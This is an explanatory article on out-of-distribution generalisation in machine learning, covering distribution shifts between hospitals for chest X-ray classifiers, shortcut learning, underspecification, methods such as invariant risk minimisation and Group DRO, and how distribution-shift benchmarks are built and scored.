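# Out-of-distribution generalisation and whether learned task representations transfer across contexts

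## What changes when a system leaves its training conditions

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a learned system's ability to perform well on inputs that come from a different source than its training examples. Those examples might be labelled photographs or long stretches of text, and the probability distribution they came from is called the training distribution. New inputs from that distribution are in-distribution, and inputs from any other are out-of-distribution. A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution at training and the distribution at use. Such shifts are common, and happen, for example, when a hospital buys a new scanner or when people start using a chatbot in a language that was rare in its training text.

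When a system performs a task, some internal state determines which task it performs. Researchers also ask whether that state has the same effect in new contexts.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained classifiers on chest X-rays from two American institutions, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, and tested them on X-rays from both and from a third network in Indiana. Each institution is an environment, or domain, meaning a source of data with its own distribution. The main measure was the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen sick patient than to a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The NIH classifier scored 0.750 on new NIH patients and 0.695 on Mount Sinai patients. The Mount Sinai classifier scored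 0.802 on new Mount Sinai patients and 0.717 on NIH patients. Neither did detectably worse in Indiana than at the institution where it was trained, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so that comparison is weak.

### Networks and their internal states

These classifiers are neural networks, which are functions made of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes a new list to the next layer. In an X-ray classifier, the first list holds the brightness of the pixels and the last holds a probability for each disease. Training adjusts the parameters over many examples to bring the outputs closer to the labels. Zech and colleagues used a network with 6,963,081 parameters, which is very small by the standards of 2026.

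An activation is the list of numbers that one layer computes for one input. Activations differ from input to input, while parameters stay fixed once training ends. An internal state, such as an activation, represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the network uses that information to produce its behaviour. For example, a classifier's activations could carry information about which hospital took a picture without that information affecting the diagnosis, in which case they would not represent the hospital.

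A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Most current ones contain attention heads, which work in parallel within a layer. At each position in the text, a head computes how much weight to give each earlier position and brings forward information from those with high weight. The prompt is the text that a user or developer gives the model when using it. It is part of the context, which is everything that surrounds an input during use, including the prompt's format, the language, the earlier conversation, and the practical setting.

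A prompt can also set a task by example, which is called in-context learning. If a prompt gives three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word, a capable model will usually answer in French. The model's parameters don't change, so whatever sets the task to translation must be in its activations.

Fine-tuning changes a network's parameters by continuing its training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Zech and colleagues took a network already trained to classify everyday photographs and fine-tuned it on X-rays. Fine-tuning can update all of a network or only part of it. In *From Adults to Children*, Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) compared three versions: training only a final classification layer on top of a frozen network, also training the network's last block, and training everything.

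Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of labelled answers. The model produces an output, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers commonly train chatbots with several of these methods in sequence, so a chatbot's "training distribution" is several distributions: a large body of text, then example conversations, then the model's own graded answers.

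### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Write x for an input, here an X-ray, and y for its label, here pneumonia or no pneumonia. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of image and label. It splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x)

The joint distribution p(x, y) can be factored as p(x) p(y | x), where p(x) describes which images arrive and how often, and p(y | x) is the probability of pneumonia given the image. It can also be factored as p(y) p(x | y), where p(y) is the prevalence of pneumonia and p(x | y) describes how sick and healthy chests look in the images. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the shifts that hospitals face by which of these factors changes.

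**Covariate shift** is a change in p(x) while p(y | x) stays the same (a "covariate" is an input variable). Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines, which staff wheel to patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. All of Indiana's came from outpatients. A classifier moved from Indiana to Mount Sinai therefore receives a different mix of X-rays. If each X-ray would still warrant the same diagnosis, the shift is purely covariate. Even then, the classifier may have learned the right diagnoses only for the kind of X-ray it was trained on. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that nothing guarantees performance on variation that was missing from the training data.

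**Label shift** is a change in p(y) while p(x | y) stays the same. Medical researchers call it prevalence shift. In the data of Zech and colleagues, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Suppose that pneumonia looks the same on film in all three places. The probability of pneumonia given a particular image still differs between them, because Bayes' rule makes it depend on prevalence:

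p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x)

This kind of shift is easy to correct when someone knows the new prevalence. The correction multiplies the classifier's probability for each label by the ratio of the new prevalence to the old, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. It needs no new labelled images, but it assumes that the original probabilities were accurate, which for neural networks they often are not. Few people seem to make this kind of correction. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, looked at 53 published works on medical image datasets and found one that explicitly mentioned recalibrating a model's probabilities.

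**Concept shift** is a change in the rule that connects inputs to labels. The labelling program for Mount Sinai marked an X-ray as positive whenever the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which was a looser policy than at NIH or in Indiana. The same film could count as positive in New York and negative in Indiana. Castro and colleagues call this annotation shift. They see no clear solution without assumptions about how the policies differ, so someone may have to relabel the data.

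Abdelsamea and colleagues define concept shift as any change in p(y | x). Taken literally, this also covers most label shift, because p(y | x) changes with prevalence under Bayes' rule. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives a stricter definition for cases where the image determines the label, in which p(y | x) changes while p(x) stays fixed, so the same images appear as often as before but with different labels.

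Real moves between hospitals mix these shifts. Zech and colleagues attribute Mount Sinai's very high pneumonia rate to sicker patients and looser labelling, so the 34.2% is part label shift and part concept shift, in unknown proportions. It is also hard to tell from a classifier's outputs which shift has happened. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) explain in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that a sudden rise in positive results could come from an outbreak or a new scanner, and that correcting for an outbreak can do serious damage if the scanner was the cause. In their tests on mammograms, with samples of 250 exams, a detector that compared only the classifier's outputs detected a change of scanners 25% of the time. Detectors that compared image features extracted by a trained network did so at least 80% of the time.

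Castro and colleagues note that learning from the training data is arguably pointless if every part of the joint distribution may change without limit. Any claim that a system generalises therefore rests on an assumption, often unstated, about what the new setting shares with the old one.

### What a positive result means at two hospitals

Label shift, a change in how common each class is, can change the meaning of an output even when the classifier works as before. For example, a diagnostic test might flag 90% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clear 90% of those who don't (its specificity). If half the people tested have the disease, 90% of positive results are correct, but if only 1% have it, about 8% are.

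At a hospital where 10% of patients have pneumonia, 100 out of every 1,000 are sick. The test flags 90 of them, along with 90 of the 900 healthy patients, so 50% of its 180 positive results are correct.

At a hospital where the prevalence is 40%, the test flags 360 of the 400 sick patients and 60 of the 600 healthy ones, so 360 of the 420 positive results are correct, about 86%.

A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by nine, whatever the starting odds, because it is nine times as likely from a sick patient as from a healthy one (90% against 10%). Odds of 1 to 9 become even, and odds of 2 to 3 become 6 to 1.

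The test's accuracy, the share of all patients it classifies correctly, is 90% at both hospitals. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the numbers of sick and healthy patients. It is the same at both hospitals only because sensitivity and specificity are equal in this example. Godau and colleagues list accuracy among the measures that depend on prevalence.

Zech and colleagues set the threshold separately for each test set so that their classifiers would catch 95% of pneumonia cases, as a screening tool might. The NIH classifier was worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones at Mount Sinai than at NIH. Its AUC fell from 0.750 to 0.695, and its specificity fell from 24.7% to 21.2%. But two measures that a clinician might well check were higher at Mount Sinai. Accuracy rose from 25.5% to 47.6%, and the share of positive results that were correct rose from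 1.5% to 40.1%.

The worked example also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new setting, which amounts to assuming that p(x | y) has not changed. Textbooks usually make that assumption, though *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* adds that in practice features of the population can make both vary. With X-ray classifiers they vary a lot. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven kinds of network on each of four hospital datasets, set the decision thresholds at the original hospital and used them unchanged in new settings. In most of those settings the networks flagged nearly everyone, so sensitivity was very high and specificity very low.

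### Three questions that are easy to confuse

When somebody asks whether a system "still works" in a new setting, they may mean any of three things.

Asking whether a system generalises may mean asking whether its test scores hold up outside its training conditions. They can collapse. One network that Rafferty and Rajan trained on intensive-care data from Boston had an AUC of 0.879 on new patients from the same source but 0.501, no better than chance, on patients from Stanford. The same program had labelled both datasets, so a difference in labelling software cannot explain the drop.

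Asking whether a representation transfers can also mean asking whether the same internal state has the same function in a new context. Suppose a pattern of activation drives the output "pneumonia" at the hospital where the network was trained. It might respond to fluid in the lungs or to the type of machine that took the image. Zech and colleagues found that the hospital of origin accounted for more of the variation in their network's internal features than pneumonia did. This doesn't prove that the diagnosis depended on the hospital, but it makes it unsafe to assume that a state that correlates with pneumonia at one hospital represents pneumonia.

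A final question is whether the standard of correctness is still the same. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* gives the example of patchy, hazy areas on a chest X-ray that doctors would once have labelled as bacterial pneumonia. After 2020, they might label some of the same patterns as COVID-19 pneumonia. A classifier from 2019 would still give its old answer, through the same internal states, but that answer would now be wrong. Philosophers similarly ask what makes an internal state represent one thing and not another, and so makes it capable of being mistaken.

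The answers can differ in other combinations too. Zech and colleagues warn that a network might learn to associate portable scanners with pneumonia. If hospitals everywhere use portable scanners for their sickest patients, such a network could score well across many of them while its internal state still tracked the scanner type. In the worked example, the test responds to each patient as it did before and the standard of correctness is fixed, but half the positive results are wrong at one hospital and a seventh at the other.

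### Why held-out tests leave all three open

Researchers usually evaluate a learned system on data set aside before training. Zech and colleagues used 70% of the patients at NIH and Mount Sinai for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for the test. A held-out test is good at catching overfitting, where a network has in effect memorised its training examples and fails on new ones. But all three portions come from the same distribution, so the test estimates performance only on new data from that distribution.

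A model's score on held-out data from its training conditions can be a badly misleading estimate of its performance elsewhere. Inácio and colleagues took eight existing networks trained on other images, adapted them to X-rays of adults, and tested them on adults and then on children. Every network lost more than ten points of AUC (on a scale of 100). With only the final layer trained, two networks with similar scores on held-out adults, 85.4 and 83.4, scored 75.0 and 57.2 on children. The adult scores did not predict this gap. The adult and child images came mainly from different datasets, so age may not be the only cause of the drop, and all eight networks are small, with fewer than 90 million parameters.

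Held-out scores are also weak evidence about internal states, because a held-out set repeats whatever coincidences the training set contained. Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia classifier on pooled data from NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out pooled data, but only 0.733 on the NIH data alone, 0.805 on the Mount Sinai data alone and 0.815 on data from Indiana. In the pooled data, a network can predict pneumonia fairly well by recognising the hospital, a feature the field calls a shortcut. A network that used this shortcut and one that read the lungs could both have scored well on the pooled test.

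Held-out labels normally come from the same procedure as the training labels. Rafferty and Rajan reproduce a radiologist's report that reads "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". The automatic labeller picked up the word "pneumonia" and recorded the patient as having it. If that X-ray is in the test set, a network that repeats the mistake is marked correct. Two radiologists reviewed a sample of labels from two of the public datasets and disagreed with a substantial number of them.

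Testing a system at a second hospital helps assess its performance if someone there has labelled the images. But Castro and colleagues observe that X-rays arriving after deployment come without confirmed diagnoses, so a fall in performance can be difficult or impossible to measure once it starts to matter to patients.

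## Shortcuts, and training for relationships that hold everywhere

A shortcut, or spurious feature, is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere, such as the hospital of origin in the pooled X-rays. Shortcut learning occurs when a model learns a rule that relies on such a feature.

Ordinary training does not prevent a network from relying on shortcuts. The standard method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the training examples and adjusts the network until its average error on them is as low as possible. A rule based on a shortcut can fit those examples as well as a rule that holds in other contexts, or even better.

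### Many rules fit the same data

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data. Something other than the data then determines which one it returns.

Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In the standard model, infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference, not β or D separately. Growth of 0.1 a day fits both a disease with β = 0.6 that lasts 2 days and one with β = 0.15 that lasts 20 days. In the model, about 1.5% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 30% in the second.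 D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data several times, and the forecasts varied widely with the starting value of D.

Neural networks have millions of parameters, so they leave far more room for this. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. The copies' accuracy averaged 75.9% on held-out ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Across models of different designs, scores on ordinary and shifted images tend to rise together (a pattern called accuracy on the line), but among these copies the ordinary score barely predicted the score on corrupted images.

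Some shifts did not produce such a gap. Accuracy varied by only 0.3 points on brightened photographs and by 0.2 points on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. Even so, any two copies gave different answers to 51% of the ObjectNet photographs, compared with about 25% of the ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object. Part of the higher disagreement on ObjectNet is because the copies were wrong more often there.

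The same thing happened with a medical system close to real use. The team fine-tuned ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random starting values. For two of the copies, they plotted how well the predicted probabilities matched actual outcomes. The two plots were nearly identical for the four camera types in the training data but clearly different for a fifth, new type.

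The copies failed in different ways, which suggests that the training data did not determine which rule they learned. If the data had pushed every copy towards one bad rule, they should all have failed in the same way. A larger image model, first trained on about 300 million photographs, showed the same pattern. Its copies varied by 0.1 points on ImageNet and 1.9 points on low-contrast images. Both models are old by the standards of 2026, so the sizes of these gaps are weak evidence about current systems.

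### Two rules for the same parentheses

It is hard to tell which rule each copy has learned when the inputs are photographs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built a task that let them identify the rule. Their networks read strings of opening and closing parentheses and answered true or false. One possible rule, equal-count, is true if the string has as many opening as closing parentheses. The other, nested, also requires that closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones at any point when reading from the left. The string "()(())" satisfies both rules, while ")(" satisfies only equal-count.

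Each of the million training strings satisfied both rules or neither, so a network could score perfectly by learning either one. Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers (the type of network behind most language models), varying the number of layers and attention heads, the starting values, the order of the data, and weight decay, a setting that pushes parameters towards zero during training. All 270 scored at least 99% on held-out strings. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings that satisfied the equal-count rule but not the nested rule.

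The networks fell into clusters. One classified nearly all the new strings as true, as the equal-count rule requires, and another classified most of them as false, in line with the nested rule. A third answered true whenever the string began with an opening parenthesis. These networks did not follow that rule on the training data, where it would have mislabelled half of the false strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks picked up the rule early in training, then learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. Only single-layer networks without weight decay ended up in this third cluster, though other single-layer networks seemed to pass through the same phase before they settled on counting.

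A finite set of examples always fits more than one rule (the starting point of Saul Kripke's sceptical argument about meaning). A common answer is that training favours the simplest, but this is of limited help because which rule is simpler seems to depend on the network. Weight decay should favour simple rules, and it did make the networks more consistent, but it pushed those with one or three layers towards counting and those with two layers towards nesting.

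Li and colleagues could also predict, to some extent, which rule a network would follow on new strings by examining its internal workings on familiar ones. Some attention heads gave more or less weight to a parenthesis depending on how deeply nested it was, and networks with such heads usually followed the nested rule on new strings. But disabling the heads showed that some types had been working against that rule. Many heads also behaved differently on the new strings, with a quarter of one common type switching to a different pattern. So an internal state can be a good predictor of the rule a network follows without implementing that rule. These networks were very small, with at most three layers, and larger ones could behave differently.

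### Coloured MNIST, where the shortcut is the better rule

In the parenthesis task the two rules tie. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, designed a task where the shortcut wins. They started from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in grey, and made three environments, two for training and one for testing. Each image gets its label and its colour in three steps:

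1. The provisional label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. A random flip reverses this label 25% of the time. The result is the final label, the one a network has to predict.
3. The image is red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, except that another random flip reverses the colour 20% of the time in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

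A network that recognises the digit's shape perfectly is right 75% of the time in every environment, because a quarter of the labels are wrong. A network that uses only colour is right 80% of the time in the first training environment, 90% in the second, and 10% in the test environment.

The most accurate policy in training is to follow colour and ignore shape. When the two point to different labels, colour is more likely to be right, since it matches the label 85% of the time across the two training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network with standard training, and it scored 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. The training score is slightly above the 85% achievable from colour alone, so the network had probably also memorised some of the noise.

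Neither more data of the same kind nor a better optimiser would fix this, because the colour rule is the best rule for the pooled training data. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, as distinct from underspecification, and it would affect every copy of the network.

The example depends on the label noise. Without it, shape would be right 100% of the time and colour at most 90%, so plain training would reward learning shape over colour. But many real shortcuts resemble this noiseless case. A cow's shape is enough to identify it, yet classifiers trained mostly on cows in pastures have failed on cows at the beach.

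### Why training takes a shortcut it does not need

*Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies such failures in deliberately easy tasks, where the reliable feature always gives the right answer and the shortcut does so only some of the time. It traces the failures to two kinds of imbalance in the data, which it calls statistical skew and geometric skew.

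**Statistical skew** comes from stopping training after a finite time. Suppose a classifier must distinguish cows (+1) from camels (−1) using two inputs, shape and background. Shape always equals the label, while background (+1 for grass, −1 for sand) equals it 90% of the time. The classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs "cow" if the sum is positive. The ideal classifier gives background a weight of zero.

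Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. If both weights start at zero, the first step raises the weight on background by 0.8 for every 1.0 on shape, because background agrees with the label 90% of the time and disagrees 10% of the time. With an exponential loss, one of those that Nagarajan and colleagues analyse, the weight on background then settles near ½ ln(0.9/0.1), or about 1.1, where the effect of the typical examples balances that of the exceptions. The weight on shape keeps growing, but only as fast as the logarithm of the training time. The relative influence of the background therefore fades, but halving it means squaring the training time, and nobody trains for that long. In this small example the classifier eventually gets cows on sand right, but its margin for error is smaller there, and an unusually bright patch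 of sand could change the answer.

**Geometric skew** would remain even if training ran forever. Long training of this kind leads to the max-margin classifier, which separates all the training examples by a set margin with the smallest possible weights. Shape in a real image consists of thousands of numbers, and fitting many examples through those features generally takes larger weights than fitting a few. The classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the background to classify the many cows on grass, and using shape mainly to correct the result for the few cows on sand.

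In an extreme case, 100 examples have no shape features in common, so the classifier has to fit each one using a separate feature. The background matches the label for 90 of them. The squares of the weights add up to 100 if the classifier ignores the background, and to about 37 if it makes the best use of it.

Nagarajan and colleagues prove that in their easy tasks a linear classifier relies on the shortcut only if at least one of the two skews is present. In an experiment with MNIST digits, they added a feature to stand in for the background. As they strengthened the link between that feature and the label in training, accuracy fell steadily on test data with the link reversed. They also found that both skews affect neural networks on altered versions of standard image datasets.

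A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the reliable feature. The best-known evidence comes from deep feature reweighting, or last-layer retraining, a method that Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2023. As Delzer and Bender (2026) describe it in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, researchers first train a network in the ordinary way on biased data, then retrain only the final layer on a smaller balanced set, with as many cows on sand as on grass. In the original experiments, a balanced set a quarter of the size of the training set gave results similar to those of much more elaborate methods. Since the earlier layers never changed, their activations must already have contained the information about the reliable feature, and the final layer had given it too little weight before retraining.

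### The argument from causes

Last-layer retraining works only if someone knows what the shortcut is and can balance the data. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method that could identify which relationships to trust, given only data from several environments. Their argument relies on causal mechanisms staying the same when other things change.

They illustrate it with three quantities. X₁ is random, with variance σ². Y equals X₁ plus noise with the same variance, and X₂ equals Y plus noise with variance 1. So X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect. The aim is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂ across environments that differ in σ².

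A standard regression on X₁ alone has a best coefficient of 1 in every environment. A regression on both inputs fits better, but its best coefficients, 1/(σ² + 1) for X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) for X₂, depend on the environment. They are about 0.09 and 0.91 when σ² = 10, and about 0.05 and 0.95 when σ² = 20, so nearly all the weight goes to X₂, which is an effect of Y. If someone intervenes to set X₂ to a million, Y does not change, because changing an effect does not change its cause, but the regression on both inputs predicts about 900,000 or more.

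In this framework, an intervention replaces the equation for one variable and leaves the other equations unchanged. Arjovsky and colleagues consider every intervention that does not change the average of Y given its direct causes. They state that a predictor is invariant across all the resulting environments exactly when it uses only the direct causes of Y. Nobody can observe every possible environment, so the hope is that a relationship that holds across several different ones is causal and will hold in the rest.

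It is less clear what counts as a cause in a photograph, because pixels do not cause one another. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss this in an invented dialogue between two students. One recalls the view that the digit a writer has in mind causes the image, so the label is the cause. The other replies that most image labels come from people who looked at the image, so the image causes the label. If the labellers are consistent, that relationship is stable and plain training has a good chance of working. The students agree that an X-ray paired with a biopsy result is different, because that label does not come from the image. So the case for the method is weakest on ordinary labelled photographs and stronger in medicine.

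### The invariant risk minimisation objective

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) turns the causal argument into a training objective. It divides a network into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns those features into an answer. Let Rᵉ be the average loss in environment e. IRM looks for the Φ and w that

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), subject to w minimising Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) for every training environment e

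The first part is ordinary training. The condition after it requires a representation for which the same classifier is the best in every environment. Shape meets this condition because it predicts the label correctly with probability 0.75 in both training environments, but colour does not, because red means "label 1" with probability 0.8 in one and 0.9 in the other.

The condition is itself an optimisation problem, nested inside the main one, which makes it hard to solve directly. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace it with a penalty. They fold the whole network into Φ, multiply its output by a dummy number w fixed at 1, and minimise

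Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇w Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

The gradient measures how fast the loss in an environment would change if w moved slightly away from 1. If it is zero in every environment, scaling the network's output up or down would not lower the loss in any of them. The number λ sets how much weight this condition gets relative to accuracy.

Coloured MNIST illustrates the penalty. Suppose a rule outputs +a for red and −a for green, where a larger a means more confidence. With the usual logarithmic loss, the gradient is a(σ(a) − q), where σ(a) is the probability that the output represents and q is how often the rule is right in an environment. The gradient is therefore zero when the rule's confidence matches its accuracy. Plain training on the pooled data would give a = 1.73, or 85% confidence. This is too high for the first environment and too low for the second, so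 the gradients are +0.087 and −0.087. A shape rule with 75% confidence has a gradient of zero in both.

The squares of these gradients add up to only about 0.015, while the colour rule's loss is about 0.28 lower than the shape rule's. So λ has to be around 20 before the shape rule has the lower total loss. Setting λ too high is risky, because a network that outputs 0 for every image also has a gradient of zero.

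The table gives accuracies on Coloured MNIST. The first two rows follow from how the task is built, and Arjovsky and colleagues report the rest.

| Rule or training method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Shape only (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| Plain training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Plain training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

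IRM lost nearly 17 points of accuracy in training and gained about 50 in the test, which put its test accuracy not far below that of a network that never saw the colours. But *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent attempt to reproduce the result, came close to the published figures only after a lot of tuning, and training remained unstable across random seeds. Most often, training failed because the penalty was too heavy, and the network gave the same output for every image and stayed at 50%, as expected from the arithmetic.

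### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) approaches the problem from another side. It needs someone to sort the training examples into groups, such as cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. It then picks the predictor h whose loss is lowest on whichever group it handles worst:

minimise over h: max over known groups G of R_G(h)

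In practice, the training program keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high. Delzer and Bender explain that reweighting alone is not enough, because a large network can memorise the few cows on sand and still use the background for everything else. Group DRO was therefore combined with strong weight decay and early stopping.

Whether Group DRO favours shape or colour on Coloured MNIST depends on how the groups are defined. If the groups are the four combinations of label and colour, the colour rule gets every image wrong in the two groups where colour and label disagree, while the shape rule gets 75% right in all four, so Group DRO would favour shape. If the groups are the two training environments, the colour rule's worst score is 80% and the shape rule's is 75%, so Group DRO would favour colour. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that minimising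 the worst loss across the training environments amounts to plain training with the environments reweighted. The colour rule remains at least 80% accurate however these two environments are reweighted.

The method also doesn't protect groups that nobody has listed. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove that any population with at least two groups contains at least one for which leaving it out has one of two results. Either plain training is already an optimal solution to the problem without that group, or some optimal solution performs worse on the omitted group than plain training does. They stress that this doesn't mean every omitted group does worse. In medicine, though, people often discover the relevant groups only after a system is in use.

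### How the remedies have fared

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) examines when IRM's objective selects the right predictor. In the paper's model, each example has invariant features, which relate to the label in the same way in every environment, and environmental features, whose relationship to the label changes between environments. The paper assumes unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from the objective.

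If the features combine linearly, IRM finds exactly the right predictor when there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, its solution relies on environmental features, because a weighted combination of them can relate to the label in the same way in every training environment by coincidence. Finding such a combination for E environments means solving E equations, and there is generally a solution when there are E or more features to weight. The combination satisfies IRM's condition and lowers the loss, but fails in a new environment. Coloured MNIST has enough training environments, with two for one shortcut, but three hospitals that differ in scanners, image markings, patient posture and a dozen other respects are too few.

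For non-linear networks the result is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves like the ideal one near the training data and like a plainly trained one almost everywhere else. It comes very close to satisfying IRM's penalised objective, yet its accuracy is almost zero in environments where the environmental features' relationship to the label is reversed. They show only that such a predictor exists, and training might not find it, but the objective does not steer training away from it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that the practical version of IRM can miss the invariant relationship even in very simple problems, and then do worse than plain training.

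The most damaging evidence against the whole family of methods came from Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's inventors. They built DomainBed, which tests many such methods and plain training on the same datasets under the same conditions. With careful tuning, plain training did about as well as the best of the special methods. Earlier papers had often compared a new method with a weaker version of plain training. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that this result shows only that nobody had yet found a substantial improvement on plain training, which still fails in the ways they describe.

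Gourabathina and colleagues found a similar result in 2026 when methods had no group labels for training or tuning. On GRACE, an international registry of patients with acute heart disease, accuracy on the group each method handled worst was 93.3% for plain training and 89.9% for IRM. The researchers' own method gives extra weight to examples on which a trained network does badly, and slightly corrects the network's outputs. It had the best worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets, but on GRACE it beat plain training by only 0.9 percentage points.

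Delzer and Bender tested what happens when data are scarce, as they often are in medicine. Most of their tasks used 1,000 images, 800 for training and 200 for validation (the held-out images used to choose among versions of a network). In the harder versions, the shortcut agreed with the label 98% of the time, so each minority group, in which the two disagreed, had only eight training images and two validation images. In one task, a small network had to detect breast cancer in tissue samples from two hospitals whose images differ in tint. It scored 99.0% on the validation images and 55.3% on a test set with equal numbers of images from each group.

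Last-layer retraining worked well in its original setting but barely helped on some of these tasks. In the simplest one, the network had to judge the brightness of a small square, and the brightness of the background was the shortcut. Retraining raised its accuracy, averaged over the groups, from 51.1% to 52.1%, while Group DRO raised it to 61.3%. Part of the reason is that Delzer and Bender, to keep the comparison fair, retrained the last layer on images the network had already seen, although the method's inventors recommend new ones. In most tasks the network already classified all of these images correctly, so there was almost no error left to learn from. In a task with 93 images per group, where the network still made mistakes on those images, retraining raised the average from 72.5% to 82.7%.

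Counterfactual knowledge distillation performed best overall, ranking first on six of the nine datasets. It alters images until the network changes its answer, and an expert then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it has not, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. The comparison slightly favours this method because the "expert" was a second network trained on balanced data, which provided information the other methods lacked. Bender also helped develop the method.

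Choosing the final version of a network was also a problem for all the methods that depended on group labels. Delzer and Bender chose the version with the highest accuracy averaged over the four groups of validation images. If a minority group has only two images, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image moves the overall average by 12.5 points. A network that is right about half of such a group has a one in four chance of getting both images right. Someone who tries dozens of settings and keeps the best score is therefore likely to keep a lucky one. This happened in a hair colour task where gender was the shortcut. For a method that removes the shortcut at a chosen layer of the network, layer 1 scored best on the validation images, but layer 6 scored best on the much larger test set.

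## How distribution-shift benchmarks work and what their scores predict

A distribution-shift benchmark consists of training data, at least one labelled test set from a different distribution, and a scoring rule. It lets researchers compare models and training methods under the same shift. A score can only reveal failures that the test set triggers, and researchers disagree about whether the popular benchmarks include shifts that break the shortcuts classifiers learn, such as recognising cows by the grass behind them, which fails when the cows are on a beach.

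### How researchers build the test sets

One approach is to collect a test set a second time. ImageNetV2 is a remake of the ImageNet test set that follows the original procedure for gathering and labelling photographs as closely as possible. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) points out that small differences in such remakes are enough to change models' accuracy substantially, and that people do about equally well on the old and new versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

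Another approach is to hold out whole environments. The best-known collection of such datasets is WILDS, which has ten, all drawn from the real world (*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, 2026). In one of them, Camelyon17, the task is to spot tumours in images of lymph tissue. The training images come from three hospitals and the test images from another (*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, 2025). In the wildlife dataset iWildCam, the training and test photographs come from different cameras. The satellite dataset FMoW has training images from 2002 to 2013 and test images from 2016 to 2018.

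Researchers can also alter existing test photographs, for example by adding fog or random noise. This takes little effort and is easy to control, but few deployed systems will receive images altered in exactly these ways.

### Average and worst-group accuracy

Most benchmarks report average accuracy over the whole test set. Benchmarks for shortcuts usually report worst-group accuracy, which is the model's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and shortcut, such as cows on sand.

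Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy can be far apart. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the usual task is to say whether a person's hair is blond. Very few of the men are blond, so models tend to treat being a man as evidence against blond hair. *ODP-Bench* by Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) has 180 images in its test group of blond men. In a test set of 20,000, a model that got all 180 wrong would lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

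Worst-group scores are noisier, though. If a model classifies half of 180 images correctly, the 95% margin of error is about seven points. Two methods whose worst-group scores differ by three or four points may be equally good.

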